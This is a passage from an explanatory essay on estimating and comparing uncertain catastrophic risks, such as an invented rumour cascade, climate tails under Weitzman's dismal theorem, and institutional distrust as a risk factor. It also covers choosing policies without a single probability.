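| Probability in a year | 1 in 30,000 to 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 |
| Deaths if it happens | 3,300 to 30,000 | 1,000 to 10 million |
| Share of deaths due to the cause studied | all | 1% to 50% |
| Expected deaths a year, lowest to highest | 0.1 to 9 | 0.001 to 500,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, median | 1 | 22 |
| Expected deaths a year, mean | 1.5 | 2,000 |

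The best estimates for the explosion are a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a toll of 10,000, and each could be wrong by a factor of three either way. To get the last two rows, the analyst has to decide how likely the values within each range are. Here she treats each range as uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a toll between 1,000 and 10,000 is as likely as one between 1 million and 10 million. For a range from a to b, this gives

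median = √(ab)

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

If the ranges are independent, she can multiply the results:

Cascade, median: 0.0032 × 100,000 × 0.071 ≈ 22

Cascade, mean: 0.0145 × 1,086,000 × 0.125 ≈ 2,000

The cascade's median harm is 22 times the explosion's, and its mean harm is about 1,300 times the explosion's. There is still about a one-in-five chance that the explosion does more harm.

### The corner that decides the mean

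Two-thirds of the cascade's mean comes from the possibility that the yearly probability is above 1%, the toll is above a million and rumours cause more than a tenth of the deaths. The analyst gives that combination only a 3.4% chance of being true. It is also the combination she knows least about, because no cascade of that size is on record.

The mean therefore depends heavily on where she stops the range of tolls:

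| Worst toll she allows | Median expected deaths a year | Mean expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 | 260 |
| 10 million | 22 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 71 | 16,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 630 | 910,000 |

The low end of the range has little effect on the mean. If she lowers the mildest toll from 1,000 to 100, the mean falls only from about 2,000 to 1,600.

Expected harm is a mean so that rare disasters count, but that mean depends mostly on a guess about the largest toll. Using the median instead wouldn't solve the problem, because it would leave out the rare disasters. The median number of deaths per year at a chemical works is zero, for example, but the works still needs safety valves.

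Treating the three quantities as independent is another guess. If all three are high together or low together, the mean rises to about 25,000. This could happen if institutions are weaker than they look, since weak institutions could make a cascade more likely and more deadly, and leave people with little but rumour to go on. If high probabilities always go with low tolls instead, and the share stays independent, the mean falls to about 49. That might describe a country that has frequent small panics and learns from them. The median is 22 in both cases, so reporting only medians would hide how much the assumption matters.

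### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) studied the extreme case of this problem, in which nobody can say where the range ends, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He measured the harm from climate change in lost consumption rather than deaths, and called his result the "dismal theorem".

It combines a fact about statistics with an assumption about values. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve whose width economists must estimate from past data. They have to allow for a small chance that the curve is much wider than their estimate. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavy tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

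The assumption concerns how much good an extra euro does. Economists often set this marginal utility at

U′(C) = C^(−η)

where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra euro does four times as much good for someone whose consumption has halved. It does 10,000 times as much good for someone who has lost 99% of it. Towards the worst outcomes, marginal utility grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so its expected value is infinite. Taken literally, a society should give up almost all it has today in order to guarantee the future one more euro.

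Feedback is one reason to expect such tails. In a simple climate formula that Weitzman uses, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by

1.2 / (1 − g) °C

where g is the strength of the feedback. At g = 0.88 the warming is 10°C. Adding 0.067 to g, his rough allowance for gases that escape from thawing soils and similar sources, raises it to 22.6°C. The number of people a chatbot persuades has the same form, 1/(1 − k), when each convert persuades k others. Moderate uncertainty about k therefore becomes enormous uncertainty about the size of a cascade as k approaches 1.

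Critics have mainly attacked the assumption about values. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that it would oblige the world to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed a limit on marginal utility, since losing everything is terrible but not infinitely so. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one. In his model consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level after T degrees of warming, which is far harsher than most economists assume. With η = 2, his formulas give these values for an extra unit of consumption, where 1 is its value without warming:

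| Marginal utility stops rising once people have lost | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% of consumption | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| no limit | 13.0 | infinite |

Pindyck is right that any limit removes the infinity, and that with a low enough limit the thin tail can even justify more spending than the fat one. But with the fat tail, moving the limit from 91% to 99.9% multiplies the answer by 23. Weitzman had already set a limit himself, based on what a society would pay to avoid its own destruction, and warned that the result would then depend on a number nobody understands. In his view, the only legitimate way around this problem is solid knowledge that the total damage is limited. We have such knowledge for a chemical works, but it is much harder to get for a society's institutions. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more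 committed to these basic ideas than to the technicalities.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns the value of the first extra euro transferred to the future. That value can be infinite even when the best total sacrifice is modest, because a guaranteed transfer would itself rule out the worst outcomes. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that no climate policy guarantees such a transfer. Using a standard damage function and one published estimate of the tail, he found that expected welfare stays finite only if η is below 1.5, whereas a common choice is 2. He considered the objection about values the only robust one, but thought it led to the harder question of how a society should value catastrophe. Even if every citizen's aversion to ruin is limited, society's combined aversion can be unlimited, because a few extremely cautious people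 can dominate the sum.

Critics have also questioned whether the tails are fat enough. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, judged the theorem's conditions too limited to cover many uncertain situations. In his 2010 paper, he checked two databases of past economic disasters and found that neither had a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. These databases are useful evidence about depressions and wars, but less useful for a collapse severe enough to stop people from keeping statistics.

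Nordhaus also suggested a practical test: include ever rarer events and see whether the best policy stops changing. His example is a rule on how far from a geological fault people may build. If planning for the 1,000-year earthquake instead of the 100-year one barely changes the distance, planners can ignore the rarest earthquakes. The estimate for the invented cascade keeps changing, because every tenfold increase in the worst toll multiplies the mean by about eight, until the worst toll reaches the whole population. The best policy might still stop changing. If no affordable programme could prevent the very worst cascades, they add nothing to the benefits of any programme, and the government can leave them out when it chooses between programmes.

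### Measuring decay by its effect on other disasters

Analysts can treat institutional decay as a risk factor, a condition that does harm mainly by making other disasters more likely or worse. This lets them avoid estimating its toll directly. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he suggests comparing the total risk with and without the factor.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain how a risk factor works. Humanity has three layers of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or survive and rebuild afterwards. The chance that a threat gets through all three is

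p = c × g × e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that it then becomes global and e the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves p. Most measures against a particular threat strengthen one layer, but a risk factor such as bad global governance can weaken all of them. If it raises each probability by 20%, p rises by 73%.

The same arithmetic works for expected deaths. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year when people trust health officials, and would kill 1 million people. Suppose also that distrust raises the chance to 1.2% by delaying reports of early cases, and raises the toll to 1.5 million by leading people to refuse vaccines.

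With trust: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

With distrust: 0.012 × 1,500,000 = 18,000 expected deaths a year

Distrust therefore adds 8,000 expected deaths a year. The analyst didn't have to decide when trust had "collapsed", and the answer is in deaths rather than points on an index. But she still needs the two multipliers. If the toll with distrust could be from 1.1 million to 2 million, distrust adds between 3,200 and 14,000 expected deaths a year, a far narrower range than the cascade's.

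Researchers can also look for evidence about the multipliers. In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found fewer Covid-19 infections where people trusted their government and each other more. But trust was not clearly related to the share of infected people who died, and trusting countries may differ from distrustful ones in other ways.

An analyst using this method can easily count the same deaths twice. A pandemic forecast based on recent experience already includes the effect of today's distrust, so it would be 18,000 expected deaths rather than 10,000. An analyst who added a separate row of 8,000 for distrust would get 26,000, but the 8,000 is the part of the pandemic total that restoring trust would prevent. The deaths prevented by removing two risk factors can also overlap, as they did for the two causes of falling vaccination. If distrust and polarisation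 each multiply the 10,000 expected deaths by 1.5, removing either one prevents 7,500 deaths, but removing both prevents only 12,500.

The method also leaves out harm that doesn't come through another disaster, such as a critic's prison sentence or the loss of the right to vote a government out. The effect isn't always bad, because people who distrust a reckless government may be safer for ignoring it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment.

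### Is a bad number better than none?

People tend to treat a risk without a number as zero, so they may ignore the chronic risks that the UK leaves unscored. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Philip Tetlock uses this episode to argue for numerical forecasts, which other people can compare and score. Ord also gave a number, one in six, for the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, because he thought readers would misunderstand him if he used only words. He warned them that his figures were rough.

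Opponents reply that a number can hide how little anyone knows. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King describe a 2011 meeting where advisers told President Obama how likely they thought it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 95% down to 40% or lower. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and Kay and King agree with him. Tetlock draws nearly the opposite lesson, that Obama should have combined the estimates rather than calling the odds fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, but one result can't show who is right about the method.

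Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, objects to the pressure on experts to agree on a single figure. He would rather they gave several answers and explained which assumptions lead to each. The estimates above of 49, 2,000 and 25,000 expected deaths each follow from a different assumption about dependence, so someone who saw only the 2,000 would be badly misled about the range.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a useful reference class and a precise model, and that it is often unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They also think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against banning something on the basis of a guess, but a much weaker one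 against funding more nurses, which restricts nobody beyond the taxes it needs. Weitzman's theorem also gives a reason not to ignore a danger just because its probability is speculative. He showed that, other things being equal, a cautious person should worry more when less is known about the probability of extreme outcomes.

Analysts can also estimate the damage from an event without estimating its probability. The US government has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. Carpenter and colleagues, who want underwriters to price imagined AI disasters, use this exercise as a model. Insurers can estimate the loss because the scenario specifies the wind, the place and the amount of caesium. A ministry could similarly ask hospitals what would happen if 30% of patients stopped coming for a month.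 Their answers would show which services would fail, but not how much to spend on prevention.

### Choosing without a single probability

An analyst who doesn't trust any one probability can use an interval. Suppose a country's institutions are either sturdy or fragile, the chance that they are fragile is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, and three programmes cost the same:

| Programme | Deaths prevented a year if sturdy | If fragile | Expected deaths prevented across the interval |
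|---|---|---|---|
| Safety valves at the chemical works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaign against medical rumours | 0 | 500 | 0.05 to 50 |
| Spare hospital capacity | 0.8 | 200 | 0.8 to 21 |

No programme is best throughout the interval, so the analyst can't rank them by expected harm, but she can work out where the best choice changes. The valves are best if the chance of fragility is below 0.1%, the hospitals if it is between 0.1% and about 0.27%, and the campaign if it is higher. Officials then have to decide only which range the chance falls in, and that is easier than estimating it exactly.

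They might also choose the hospitals because these do reasonably well in either case. At worst, the hospitals prevent about 0.2 fewer deaths a year than the valves. But if the chance of fragility is really 10%, this cautious choice prevents 29 fewer deaths a year than the campaign.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used this kind of reasoning to develop a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds of possible futures, without saying how likely each one is. They then look for the conditions that make the plan fail, change the plan to cope with them, and run the simulations again. They aim for a plan that performs acceptably in as many futures as possible, rather than one that is ideal for the most likely future.

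Lempert and David Groves reported a real application in 2010. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to part of Southern California, and its long-term plan might fail under climate change. They simulated the plan without needing anyone to agree on the probability of a drought, and found that costs could become very high if rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank more than expected and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Letting the agency adjust the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Expanding groundwater storage and water recycling early, and adding other measures if shortages seemed likely, eliminated more than 80%.

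The agency had a model that could estimate shortages from rainfall. Nobody has a comparably reliable model for estimating deaths from rumours, so a plan that looks robust to a cascade may only be robust to the futures the modellers thought of. The method also replaces the dispute about probabilities with one about which futures to include and what counts as acceptable. If a modeller adds 200 bizarre futures in which a plan fails, the plan's success rate drops, although the world is no more dangerous. Counting futures can therefore assign them implicit probabilities that nobody has defended.

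Governments can also spend on resilience, the capacity to limit harm whatever causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" measures that should help however AI develops, such as supporting a free press, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. They admit that some other measures are a gamble. Making powerful AI models widely available, for instance, could help defenders but make a superintelligent system harder to control. Even a measure without that risk uses money that could be spent elsewhere, so officials still need a rough idea of how much harm it would prevent.

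Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend putting substantial money into all three layers of defence if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Spare hospital beds would strengthen the response to a pandemic, an explosion or a war, but would help less in a cascade of medical distrust, because many of the people who needed them would refuse to come.
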